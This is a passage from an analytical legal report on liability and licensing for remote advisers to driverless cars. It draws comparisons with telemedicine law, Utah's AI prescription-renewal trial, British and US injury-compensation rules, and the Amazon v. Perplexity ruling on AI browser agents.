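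Markey's office found that no federal standards govern remote assistance. In a letter to NHTSA's administrator on 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked the agency to investigate the remote operations of companies running autonomous vehicles on US roads. His report is titled *Remote Back Seat Operators*, but he wrote that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, though they can introduce new risks without proper oversight.

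His office wants clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. It argues that remote assistants should generally hold a US licence, that companies should use evidence to set their limits on delay, and that the public should know how often staff intervene. It argues that the requirements should be much stricter for a car with nobody on board than for one with a safety driver. The report does not propose a maximum delay or a minimum training standard.

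NHTSA's November 2026 query into Waymo's school bus recall could lead investigators to examine remote advice if that advice explains some of the later violations, but the query is much narrower than what Markey requested.

NHTSA may be better placed to regulate how the car handles remote advice than to regulate the workers who give it. A rule that a car must check a remote answer against its sensors, or stay put when the link is too slow, would resemble a federal vehicle standard. A rule about where assistants live and which licence they hold would be more like driver licensing, which the states control. Florida and California already differ on such rules.

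Because of these differences, a company that runs cars in several states from one operations centre must either follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or send each car's questions only to staff whom that car's state allows to answer them.

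## Licensing remote doctors where the patient is

A company that advises cars in several states must work out which state's rules govern each answer. Doctors who treat patients by phone or video have the same problem, and US medical boards decided long ago that the rules of the patient's state apply. A doctor in Michigan who treats a patient in Texas is practising medicine in Texas and generally needs a Texas licence.

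### The patient's state governs

State medical boards license doctors and can discipline them. The North Carolina Medical Board considers medicine to be practised where the patient is, so it expects any doctor who regularly treats people in North Carolina by telemedicine (medical care at a distance) to hold a licence there. These doctors must meet the same standard of care as doctors who see patients in person, and should not use telemedicine when they cannot meet that standard.

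Requiring a licence in the patient's state makes sense because a board's strongest sanction is to take away a licence, so it has little power over a doctor who never needed one from it. If doctors needed a licence only where they were located, a North Carolina patient with a complaint about an out-of-state doctor would depend on another state's board, which might have different standards and less interest in the case.

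The Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association, recommends the same approach. In 2021 its chair set up a group to revise its telemedicine policy and study what had happened when states waived or relaxed their licensing rules. The federation unanimously adopted the resulting policy, *The Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies in the Practice of Medicine*, in April 2022, according to the American Medical Association's *Medical boards get guidance on setting rules for telemedicine*. The policy keeps the licence requirement but accepts some exceptions, including consultations between doctors, screening of prospective patients before complex referrals, and episodic follow-up care for established patients. These are recommendations, and each state writes its own list of exceptions.

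The federation defines telemedicine as care at a distance "with or without an intervening healthcare provider" (quoted in American Telemedicine Association, 2022). The distant doctor may still make the decisions when a nurse is at the bedside, so the nurse's presence does not turn the doctor into an adviser.

### What the compact does

Most states have joined the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact. A doctor applies through one member state, usually the one where they live or do most of their work, and that state's board checks their training, certification and disciplinary record. If they qualify, they choose other member states and pay each one's fee. Each of those states then issues its own full licence, though people sometimes mistake the compact for a national licence.

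A doctor who adds nine states in this way holds ten licences and answers to ten boards. The compact restates the rule that a doctor practises medicine where the patient is. If the first state revokes or suspends its licence, the others automatically take the same status. The doctor avoids submitting the same documents ten times, but each state keeps its power over how the doctor treats its residents.

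States outside the compact can still let some out-of-state doctors treat patients there. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Legal requirements for telehealth* describes one non-member state that lets out-of-state doctors treat patients they already know and have seen in person. They may also treat a patient referred to them if the visit involves a life-threatening condition.

A similar compact for remote vehicle staff would let Michigan check a worker's training once and Texas rely on the result. Texas would still issue its own permit and could withdraw it. No such compact exists, partly because few states license remote advisers.

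### Where advice becomes practice

States differ on when a doctor who advises another doctor is practising medicine. In Arkansas, this depends mainly on what the distant doctor's act does. Under section 17-95-206 of the Arkansas Code, a doctor outside the state practises medicine in Arkansas by performing an act that is part of a patient care service begun there, such as interpreting an X-ray or a pathology sample that would affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Reading the X-ray counts as practice even if the radiologist never speaks to the patient and the treating doctor is free to disagree.

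The section exempts a specialist elsewhere who provides "only episodic consultation services", an exception that was in the 2018 text of the Arkansas Code and was still there in 2024. It also exempts advice to a medical school and services not available in Arkansas. Insurers' decisions on whether to cover a treatment are exempt too, so Arkansas does not regulate everyone whose decision affects the patient, even though a refusal to pay may affect treatment more than most X-ray readings do.

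California's exemption for outside practitioners depends mainly on who has the final say. Section 2060 of the California Business and Professions Code exempts a practitioner outside the state who is "in actual consultation" with a licensed California practitioner. The outside practitioner must hold a licence in the state or country where they live, so a specialist in Manila could qualify. They may not set up an office in California, take calls from patients there or issue orders, and they may not hold "ultimate authority" over a California patient's treatment or main diagnosis.

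Arkansas and California would often agree, since Arkansas exempts the occasional specialist. Under either state's rule, a surgeon could phone an expert in another state about one difficult case. The rules are more likely to differ on routine work. A radiologist who reads scans every night for a hospital in Little Rock needs an Arkansas licence. For the same work at a California hospital, the radiologist might not need a California licence if the treating doctors make their own diagnoses, but probably would if the hospital simply adopts each reading as the diagnosis.

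An out-of-state doctor needs no Alabama licence if they provide telehealth there on fewer than ten days a year or to fewer than ten patients. Because either condition is enough, a doctor could see fifty patients over nine days without a licence. The rule is easy to apply, but the number of patients doesn't measure how much any of them depended on the doctor's judgment.

### Why the consultation exception works

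The consultation exception is tolerable because the treating doctor, who has a local licence, remains in charge. They can examine the patient, reject the advice and order another test. If they follow bad advice carelessly, the state's board can discipline them, so the state does not need power over the consultant. Malpractice law separately determines whether the consultant also owes the patient compensation.

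This reasoning assumes that the treating doctor can judge the advice. A family doctor who phones a neurosurgeon about a brain scan may not know enough to disagree. The family doctor then has ultimate authority under California's rule but in practice passes on the neurosurgeon's decision. But the family doctor still knows the patient, can notice when the advice does not fit, and could lose their licence. If software replaces that doctor, both the judgment and the accountability are in doubt.

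### Utah's prescription trial

In the United States, state and federal laws allow only licensed medical professionals to prescribe, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. Under a Utah programme, officials can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. The state signed an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, which runs an AI health service, and the trial began in January 2026.

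The signed terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Doctronic may use its AI to authorise renewals of Utah residents' existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The original list covered about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

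A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in their health. If its guidelines support a renewal, it approves one. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it must refer the patient to a doctor licensed in Utah. The patient can also request a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor.

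Doctors' involvement decreases in three phases.

| Phase | When a doctor reviews the renewal | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| One | Before it goes to the pharmacy | All, originally for the first 250 patients |
| Two | After it goes to the pharmacy | All, for the next 1,000 patients |
| Three | After it goes to the pharmacy | 5 to 10 percent each month |

The state has since made it harder to leave phase one. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the state's approval before it can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

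In phase one, the software acts as the consultant, gathering the history and making a recommendation, and a licensed doctor decides. This resembles what the consultation exception allows, although the doctor depends on a history that the software collected. In phase two, the software decides and a doctor checks afterwards, when the patient may already have the pills. By phase three, no doctor will look at most renewals. The pharmacist is then the only licensed person who routinely handles each renewal before the patient receives the drug, and pharmacists do not normally reassess whether a patient should still be taking a drug.

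### A doctor's name without a doctor's decision

Every renewal still carries a licensed doctor's name. The Utah office says this leaves "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that the licensing standards for those doctors are unchanged. But under section 15(D) of the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only part in a renewal was to be the named prescriber, and who had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

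The standards may be unchanged on paper, but the division has agreed not to apply them where the software made the decision alone. This protection probably does not cover a doctor who reviews a renewal, because that doctor does more than lend their name to it. If so, doctors risk discipline for missing a problem only if they reviewed the renewal, which discourages review. The agreement limits this effect by making review compulsory in the early phases.

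The agreement puts more responsibility on the company, making Doctronic "fully responsible" for properly monitoring, operating and maintaining what it does under the waiver. If Doctronic breaks the terms and cannot produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses and the division can use its ordinary powers. The state can also end the trial at any time without giving a reason. Doctronic has no medical licence, but it can lose its permission to operate, much as Waymo can in Texas or California.

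Harmed patients keep any legal remedies they already had. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. Utah now bars companies in its prescribing trials from broad disclaimers of liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure.

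### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had begun. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new drug interaction. Without reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

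The next day, officials refused to suspend the trial immediately. They reasoned in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the trial already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. This was a good reason not to suspend the trial immediately, but it does not justify the later phases, which are meant to test whether that doctor is necessary.

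Doctronic's best reply to the board is that human doctors often do not reassess patients either. Its proposal to the state describes clinicians renewing prescriptions without contacting the patient, or after a standard set of questions. If that is common, software that always asks the questions might be safer than a busy doctor who sometimes does not. But the software cannot examine patients and depends on them to report changes accurately. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list and become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding.

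Results from the first five months are encouraging but limited. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal in 97 percent of cases. The 97 percent figure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if one doctor objected. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

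The AI's mistakes were mostly on the cautious side. When it declined to renew, doctors thought it had been too cautious 31 percent of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would make it more useful, but the safety figures the state is collecting from the current version would no longer fully describe it.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic did not set a minimum rate at which the company's decisions had to match doctors' decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was stricter with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines. It requires more than 98 percent agreement with doctors over Legion's first 250 requests, and more than 99 percent over the next 1,000. Neither of Doctronic's figures would meet the 98 percent requirement, although the two companies handle different drugs and may count disagreements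 differently.

Seven months into the trial, Doctronic was still in phase one, in which the software advised a doctor, so the state's results did not yet show what happens when no doctor checks first.

### Giving the software a licence

By October 2026, Utah had trials with Legion, August AI and Nolla Health as well as Doctronic (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Nolla's system goes beyond renewals and can diagnose mild acne and recommend creams and gels to treat it. In the first stage, two independent Utah doctors must approve each of its prescriptions.

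The state has not decided what should replace these temporary waivers. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists four possibilities. One would keep AI under a collaborating doctor. Another is modelled on a doctor's career, with training that the federal Food and Drug Administration evaluates, a supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. The remaining two rely on clinical trials and on monitoring the system throughout its use.

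Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for the states, has written a *Clinical AI Services Act* that would make autonomous clinical AI "an independent, new class of healthcare provider". The drafters want to treat such AI as a professional service under state law rather than a commercial device under federal law.

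A licence for software could require evidence of competence, and the state could withdraw it from every copy at once. But software has no career to lose, so the incentive to be careful would have to fall on the company, making the licence more like Texas's authorization for driverless fleets than a doctor's licence. Licensing can also be a formality, as it was under Texas's old traffic code, which treated an engaged driving system as licensed.

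Federal law may limit states' power to let AI prescribe. Utah and Doctronic regard prescribing as a matter of medical licensing, which belongs to the states. But Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, regards the law as unsettled at best. It points to a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, and reasons that the bill would be unnecessary if existing law clearly allowed this.

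### The school bus as a medical consultation

Suppose Texas regulated advice to driverless cars the way states regulate advice to doctors. The Michigan agent's work on January 12 was a little like a radiologist's. The agent looked at images from another state, reported what they showed, and left someone else to act on the report.

Under a rule like Arkansas's, the agent would have been practising in Texas, because the answer was part of a journey under way there and affected what the car did next. The exception for episodic consultation would not cover someone whose job is answering queries from cars, though it might cover an engineer whom Waymo called about one strange case. A threshold like Alabama's would not exempt a full-time agent for long, since the agent would soon pass both ten days and ten cars.

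The agent would seem to do better under a rule like California's, because the agent only answered a question and gave no orders. But the exemption covers consultation with a licensed local practitioner, and there was none, because the Jaguar was empty and Texas had stopped treating driving systems as licensed four months earlier. Even if the car counted as the practitioner, the agent might have had ultimate authority over the "diagnosis", unless the car checked the answer against its own sensors.

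Both rules would therefore probably require the agent to hold a Texas licence. A medical licence gives a board power over a particular doctor. An ordinary driving licence would not serve the same purpose, because states accept visiting drivers' licences from other states. A special Texas permit for remote advisers would let the state remove someone who kept misreading scenes, though it probably would not have prevented this mistake.

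Utah's rule on difficult cases might have done more in the Waymo case. When Doctronic's AI cannot resolve a case, it must hand the whole case to a doctor licensed in the patient's state, who decides. Waymo's car asked a remote agent for one fact and made the decision itself. Had the car been required to hand over the decision, the agent would have had to consider whether it was safe and legal to pass the bus, and would have known that the car would act on the answer.

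The drawback of that approach is that the remote person would be closer to driving the car than to advising it. They would need a clear view of the road, enough time to study it and the authority to keep the car stopped.

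## Who pays when the advice was wrong

A state can use licensing to stop a bad adviser from working, and it can cite a company whose car broke the law, but separate rules govern compensation for injuries. If the Jaguar on East Oltorf Street had hit a parent crossing to the bus in Britain, an insurer would pay first, even though it had done nothing wrong. In the United States, the parent would normally have to show that somebody was at fault or that the car was defective.

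### The British insurer pays first

Ordinary motor insurance compensates other people only when the driver is liable, but a driverless car can injure someone without any driver to blame. Parliament dealt with this in Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which has been in force since April 2021.

1. The vehicle must be on the Secretary of State's list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves. It must also have been "driving itself" at the time, which means that no individual was controlling it and it did not need an individual to monitor it.
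2. The vehicle must have caused the accident, at least in part. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless.
3. The insurer pays for death and injury without limit, and for damage to other people's property up to a ceiling, which was £1.2 million in 2023. If a public body runs the vehicle without insurance, as the law allows, the body pays as owner.
4. If the victim was partly to blame, a court reduces the payment accordingly.
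5. Once a judgment or settlement has fixed the amount, the insurer can claim from anyone else who was liable to the victim.

The words "at least in part" matter most for remote advice. An adviser's wrong answer might be the main cause of a collision, but the car that acted on it would still be one of the causes, so the insurer would have to pay. Any argument about the adviser would come at the fifth step, after the victim has been paid.

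The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 would not apply if a court decided that the remote person had been controlling the car, because the car would then not have been driving itself. British courts treat the difference between advice and control as a matter of degree, so a dispute over it could still delay a victim's claim.

Under the Act, if an insured owner fails to install an update that they know, or ought to know, is safety-critical, the insurer must still pay an injured stranger. It can then recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows. The policy can also exclude cover for the owner's own injuries in that case. If Waymo's school bus fix had been an update for privately owned cars, an owner who ignored it could have had to pay for the accident.

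To recover money at the fifth step, an insurer needs evidence of what went wrong. The Department for Transport expects cars to record when they start and stop driving themselves, when a person brakes or steers, and when they detect a collision. After a collision they would also have to keep sensor data and the system's commands. The department's list does not include the car's requests to its remote staff or their replies. Without a record of that exchange, an insurer might never learn that an adviser had been involved. The department is considering making companies keep basic data for 39 months, which covers the three years a victim has to sue plus three months to retrieve the records.

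These rules have had little use so far. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), companies that want to run pilots without a safety driver must have their vehicles listed, hold insurance that covers the insurer's liability under the 2018 Act, and show that any remote assistance is "limited to advice only". *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported on 4 September that no operator in London had completed the first stage of the driverless permit. Licensed drivers must still monitor Wayve's cars there, so the cars are not driving themselves under the Act, and an injured passenger would claim against the driver's ordinary insurance.

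### Several defendants, each blaming the others

When a person steers a car from an office, a crash victim does not benefit from the 2018 Act. According to the Law Commission, the victim would normally claim against both the driver and the driver's employer. The driver must have insurance against their own negligence, and the employer is also liable for it. This works well enough when the driver simply made a mistake.

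When the connection drops and the software that should stop the car also fails, the victim might have to sue the company that employs the driver, the mobile network and the software developer, and each could blame the others. One respondent to the Commission's consultation said that a broadband service can slow down as the provider adds customers, so the victim might never be able to prove that the service was inadequate on the day. If the cause was a hidden defect, a company that had taken all reasonable care could escape liability, leaving the victim to sue the manufacturer. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers said that such claims often fail because manufacturers can afford expensive litigation. A victim who sues the wrong company in England may also have to pay that company's legal costs, which could use up any damages they win.

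The Law Commission concluded that victims should not have to prove fault. It proposed that every licensed operator hold a single no-fault insurance policy covering self-driving, remote driving and any failed handover between the two. The victim would not need to know whether a person or the software had been in charge, or whether an employee had been driving the car or only advising it.

Under this proposal the insurer could still claim from others at fault, but the Commission saw no point in the insurer suing the operator, its own customer, when raising the premium would be cheaper. This is sensible if the operator employs its remote staff. If a separate call centre employs them, the insurer has a good reason to sue the call centre, which is not its customer. The Commission hoped that insurance contracts would prevent claims against individual remote drivers, because employers would end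 up paying for the drivers' cover anyway.

The government has not adopted the proposal. The Department for Transport has said only that a policy for a driverless vehicle may also need to cover remote human intervention during the journey.

### Negligence, employers and defective products

The United States has no general equivalent of the 2018 Act for driverless cars. State laws that name an operator for traffic purposes often leave injury claims to ordinary law, which offers three main routes. These routes differ in how they treat an adviser's mistake when the car could have rejected the advice.

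The victim's most direct route is a negligence claim against the adviser. The victim must show that the adviser owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury. The claim should rarely fail on causation, although the adviser's lawyer would argue that the car made its own decision and so the answer was not the real cause. If it was foreseeable that the car would act on the answer, the car's failure to reject it is usually a second cause of the accident, which may reduce the adviser's share of the blame.

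Few victims would want to sue someone who earns a wage for answering queries. But a company must pay for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well. If the Jaguar had injured someone, this rule could have made the Michigan agent's employer pay for the wrong answer without proof that the company itself had been careless. The car's ability to reject the answer would not help the employer much if the employer also ran the car.

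An employer is liable in this way only if the employee is. If advisers legally owe no duty to people on the road, the company is not liable under this rule, however careless the adviser was. The rule also does not usually cover independent contractors, so a company that bought its remote advice from a call centre might avoid liability under it. The victim could still argue that the company was careless in choosing or instructing the call centre.

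Under the third route, product liability, the car's manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect in the car. For a design defect, the victim commonly has to show that a safer design was feasible. The defect would lie in how the car requests advice and how much it relies on the reply, because the adviser's answer is a service and a wrong answer is not itself a product defect. A feasible safer design might keep the car still until a second person confirms the answer.

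The car's ability to reject advice hurts Waymo most when the advice was wrong. After an injury, the victim's lawyer would ask why a system that Waymo says can reject suggestions had accepted a false one. If Waymo replied that the car could not check the advice, the lawyer would ask why the car had relied on a single answer. Waymo could respond that a person reading clear images is the best check available, and that no design can prevent every human error. A jury might accept that. The victim would also need experts and the company's records to make the case at all.

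### What a doctor on the telephone owes

This leaves open whether a remote adviser owes a duty to strangers. Injury cases about driverless cars are still rare, but courts have much more experience with doctors who advise on patients they never meet.

In August 2014, Susan Warren went to a clinic in Hibbing, Minnesota, with abdominal pain, fever and chills. Tests showed a very high white blood cell count. The nurse practitioner who saw her, Sherry Simon, thought she had an infection and needed to be hospitalized. Simon could not admit her, so she phoned the local hospital, which assigned the call at random to Richard Dinter, one of the doctors on duty to decide admissions. By Simon's account, Dinter said during their call of about ten minutes that the results probably came from diabetes and that Warren did not need to be admitted. Dinter denied refusing admission, and they disagreed about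 which results Simon had shared. Simon also asked a doctor at her own clinic, who agreed that diabetes could explain the blood count. Warren went home with medicine for diabetes and pain. Three days later her son found her dead from sepsis caused by an untreated infection.

Her son sued Dinter and the hospital. Two lower courts dismissed the claim because Dinter had never been Warren's doctor. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019) the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed them. It held that a doctor can owe a duty of care without a doctor-patient relationship if it is reasonably foreseeable that the person will rely on the doctor's advice and be harmed if it is careless. The court relied on its own 1919 decision about a doctor who wrongly told parents that their daughter's scarlet fever was no longer contagious, and the parents caught it. It had also applied the idea to a lawyer who told a woman that she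 had no case, and she missed the deadline to sue as a result.

The court ruled that a jury could hear the claim, but it did not decide whether Dinter had been careless. It stressed that he had made a formal decision under the hospital's procedure, and it declined to rule on "curbside" consultations, in which one doctor informally asks another for an opinion. The dissenting judges thought Dinter could not have foreseen that Simon would fail to make reasonable decisions of her own. The majority answered that one professional's mistake does not excuse an earlier mistake by another.

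The Kansas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Irvin v Smith* (2001). Ashley Irvin, aged 12, had a tube that drained fluid from her brain, and she was having seizures. Lindall Smith, the specialist who admitted her to a hospital in Wichita, phoned Richard Gilmartin, a child neurologist. They discussed her case at length and planned a test of the tube for the next morning. Before the test, her condition collapsed and she suffered severe brain damage. The court held that Gilmartin had owed her no duty that evening, because he was not on call, had no contract requiring him to attend patients there, and had given an informal opinion to the doctor in charge. The court cited a Michigan case in which the treating doctor could use a colleague's opinion "as he saw fit".

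Kansas does not protect everyone who gives advice by telephone. In *Adams v. Via Christi*, also from 2001, the same court upheld a finding that a family doctor owed a duty to a pregnant woman he had not seen for about four years. The woman's mother had phoned him about her daughter's abdominal pain, and he had said such pain was not unusual. The pregnancy was ectopic (outside the womb), and the woman died. Her mother did not have the medical knowledge to question him, whereas Smith was a specialist with the patient in his own hospital.

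A later case, *Miller v. Hutchinson Regional Medical Center* (Kansas Court of Appeals, 2023), falls between these two. An emergency doctor phoned the neurologist on call about a woman with stroke-like symptoms. By the emergency doctor's account, the neurologist agreed that she had a migraine and could go home. She then had a disabling stroke. The neurologist had not examined her or seen her records, but he had agreed to take such calls in return for the right to admit his own patients. The court held that a jury could reasonably find that he owed her a duty, and called the Kansas standards "ragged". It also described an earlier case in which a surgeon owed no duty, even though he was on call, because he had declined to come in and had given no medical opinion.

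*Curbside Consults in Clinical Medicine* (2022) surveyed court opinions in all 50 states and found that most, like Kansas, require a doctor-patient relationship before a doctor can be liable for advice. Some courts will infer that relationship for a doctor who is on call. Only a minority of states, like Minnesota, rely on foreseeable harm alone.

### Reliance, and the freedom to say no

Two facts explain much of why the courts treated Dinter and Gilmartin differently. Dinter should have expected Simon to act on his answer, because the hospital had given him the job of deciding. Smith could weigh Gilmartin's opinion against his own observations and order something else. The Kansas court framed its decision in terms of the doctor-patient relationship, but the informality it relied on largely meant that the treating doctor stayed in charge.

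On reliance, the Michigan agent looks like Dinter, because answering was the agent's job and the car's system sent the question because it had not resolved the point. On the freedom to reject advice, Waymo would compare the car to Smith, since the car's system decides what to do with an answer. But Smith could examine the patient and look at X-rays, while the car had probably already got what it could from its cameras, and the freedom to reject advice matters little when the recipient cannot detect that the advice is wrong.

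A remote agent's duty to the people a car may hit should depend on whether the car can check the agent's advice. An agent who supplies a fact that the car cannot verify should owe that duty. The case for a duty is weaker when the agent suggests a path, because the car can check the path before it moves.

A court might not need the medical cases, because the doctor-patient relationship is a requirement of malpractice law, and a driver owes pedestrians a duty of care without any prior relationship. An adviser's lawyer would reply that the adviser is not driving. The medical cases would then be useful because they deal with someone who affects a stranger only through another decision-maker.

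The main objection to Minnesota's approach is that it will discourage advice. The American Medical Association and two Minnesota associations made this argument to the court, and Erika Miller (2020), in *Torts*, argued that the foreseeability standard was too broad and could end curbside consultations. *Curbside Consults in Clinical Medicine* counters that there is no evidence of such an effect, and no good evidence that informal consultations are accurate enough to deserve special protection. The objection is weak for remote vehicle staff in any case, because they are paid to answer and the company cannot run its service without them, whereas a doctor who takes a colleague's call is doing an unpaid favour and can stop.

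### One loss of 1,000,000

Suppose a driverless car passes a stopped school bus because a remote adviser answered its question wrongly, and it hits a parent who has stepped into the road while looking at a phone. The parent's losses are 1,000,000. A court puts 40 percent of the fault on the adviser, 50 percent on the company for the car's design and the wording of the question, and 10 percent on the parent. The adviser is an independent contractor with no insurance and 20,000 in assets.

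The parent's own share reduces the claim to 900,000. In states that apply joint liability, each wrongdoer owes the victim that whole amount, and one who pays it must recover the others' shares from them. If the state applies separate shares instead, each wrongdoer owes only its own percentage.

| Rule | Who pays the parent | Parent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | The company pays 900,000, then claims 400,000 from the adviser and gets 20,000 | 900,000 |
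| Separate shares | The company pays 500,000 and the adviser 20,000 | 520,000 |
| Separate shares, but the adviser is the company's employee | The company pays 900,000, because it answers for both shares | 900,000 |
| Britain's 2018 Act | The insurer pays 900,000, then claims from whoever was liable | 900,000 |

Under joint liability, the company bears the 380,000 that the adviser cannot pay; under separate shares, the parent does. Separate shares also give a company a reason to use contractors, since the same mistake costs the company 400,000 more if an employee makes it.

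Texas combines the two rules. A defendant there generally owes the whole amount only if its responsibility is greater than 50 percent. At exactly 50 percent, the company would pay 500,000. If the jury moved one percentage point of fault from the adviser to the company, the company would owe 900,000, and the parent would receive 380,000 more. A claimant who is more than 50 percent responsible recovers nothing in Texas.

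If the court follows *Irvin v Smith* and finds that the adviser owed no duty, the jury might assign the adviser no share of the fault. If it kept the ratio of the company's fault to the parent's at five to one, the company would owe about 833,000, even if each defendant paid only its own share. The parent would then recover more than if part of the damages were owed by an adviser who could not pay.

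The parent would receive nothing if the company had not been careless and its car had no defect, because an adviser with no duty would owe nothing and an employer would have no negligence to answer for. *Curbside Consults in Clinical Medicine* describes a medical equivalent, in which a general paediatrician reasonably relies on a neurologist's careless informal advice. In most states the patient may have no claim against either doctor.

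In Britain the parent would receive 900,000 in all of these variations, provided the car was insured and driving itself. The hard cases would arise between the insurer and the others. Suppose the adviser worked for a call centre. English law generally makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole of an injury they caused together, and section 5 of the 2018 Act puts anyone liable to the victim under "the same liability" to the insurer. Section 6(5) stops the insurer from using the ordinary procedure by which courts divide a loss between wrongdoers. Read literally, these sections would let the insurer claim the full 900,000 from the call centre, although its employee was only 40 percent at fault. The call centre would then have to pursue the company that designed the car for that company's share.

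## How current law treats AI agents and the people who guide them

When a listed driverless car hurts someone in Britain, its insurer must pay first and can then try to recover the money from others who were responsible. Insurers have no such duty when an AI agent wastes someone's money. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) describes a typical job for such an agent, in which a person asks it to plan and book a holiday on a limited budget. The agent picks a destination, searches for rooms, pays, and saves the boarding passes. It might also negotiate the price with the hotel's own AI agent.

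Suppose the agent finds a room for 900 but cannot tell from the hotel's terms whether the guest may cancel. It asks a support worker in another country, who misreads the terms and answers "Yes". The agent books the room, the guest falls ill, and the hotel keeps the money. Responsibility for the booking could fall on the user who set the task, the travel business that offers the agent, the developer of the model inside it, or the support worker. The worker is in a similar position to the Waymo agent in Michigan, who also answered one question for a system that then acted.

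The word "operator" is little help here because people who work on AI already use it in other senses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses it for a business that builds a product on its model, which in this example is the travel business. The EU's AI Act uses it for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain, so one agent could have several operators. Neither definition includes the person who answers the agent's questions, and neither assigns responsibility for a violation to one party, as the deeming rules in US traffic codes do.

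### Who "accessed" Amazon

In August 2026, a US appeals court considered a question close to that of remote guidance. The case involved Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, and its optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. This resembles remote assistance for a car, which sends out pictures and acts on the guidance it receives, except that here the guidance comes from software instead of a person.

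Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's site. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, after indicating that the decision was close. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers.

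The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The court reasoned that "whoever" means a person or a company and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it had to decide who was using the tool. Amazon argued that Perplexity should answer for the Assistant's autonomous steps because Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity compared the Assistant to an ordinary browser that fills in a shopper's address at checkout. The court decided that the user gained access, and that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. It was also wary of Amazon's reading because the law is mainly criminal, and ordinary shoppers could have been prosecuted for helping Perplexity break it.

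On that reasoning, a person who sent the same instructions from an office would not have accessed Amazon's computers either. The California law is broader because it also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed. The Ninth Circuit still reached the same result under that law, and pointed to the user who set the task, not the company whose servers supplied the individual steps. Georgia's definition of a vehicle's operator similarly depends on who "causes" it to move, so a Georgia court that followed this reasoning would look to whoever sent the car on its trip.

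The court limited its decision to these two laws and the facts of the case, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns developers that the result could change if a company had more control over its agent, or if its own servers contacted the website directly. If Perplexity ran the browser on its servers, it would have a much weaker defence, even though the user's request would be the same. That distinction makes sense in a law about breaking into computers, but it is a poor guide to who should pay for a bad purchase.

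In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Riedl (2025) uses the law on people who act for others to identify what could go wrong with AI agents. Riedl argues that software engineering can address several of these problems, particularly through how it divides work between a user's computer and a company's servers. After the Perplexity case, that division may also determine who is legally responsible.

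The two sides in Amazon's case against Perplexity disagreed about who the operator was. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes a trade association's complaint of "profound uncertainty about when the operator of an agentic AI tool answers". The association used "operator" to mean the company, and it argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control. EFF, a digital rights group whose brief the court quoted, summarised the ruling as holding that users operate the tool. The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, in which case the user may be the one who breaks the contract.

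### Answering for what the software tells people

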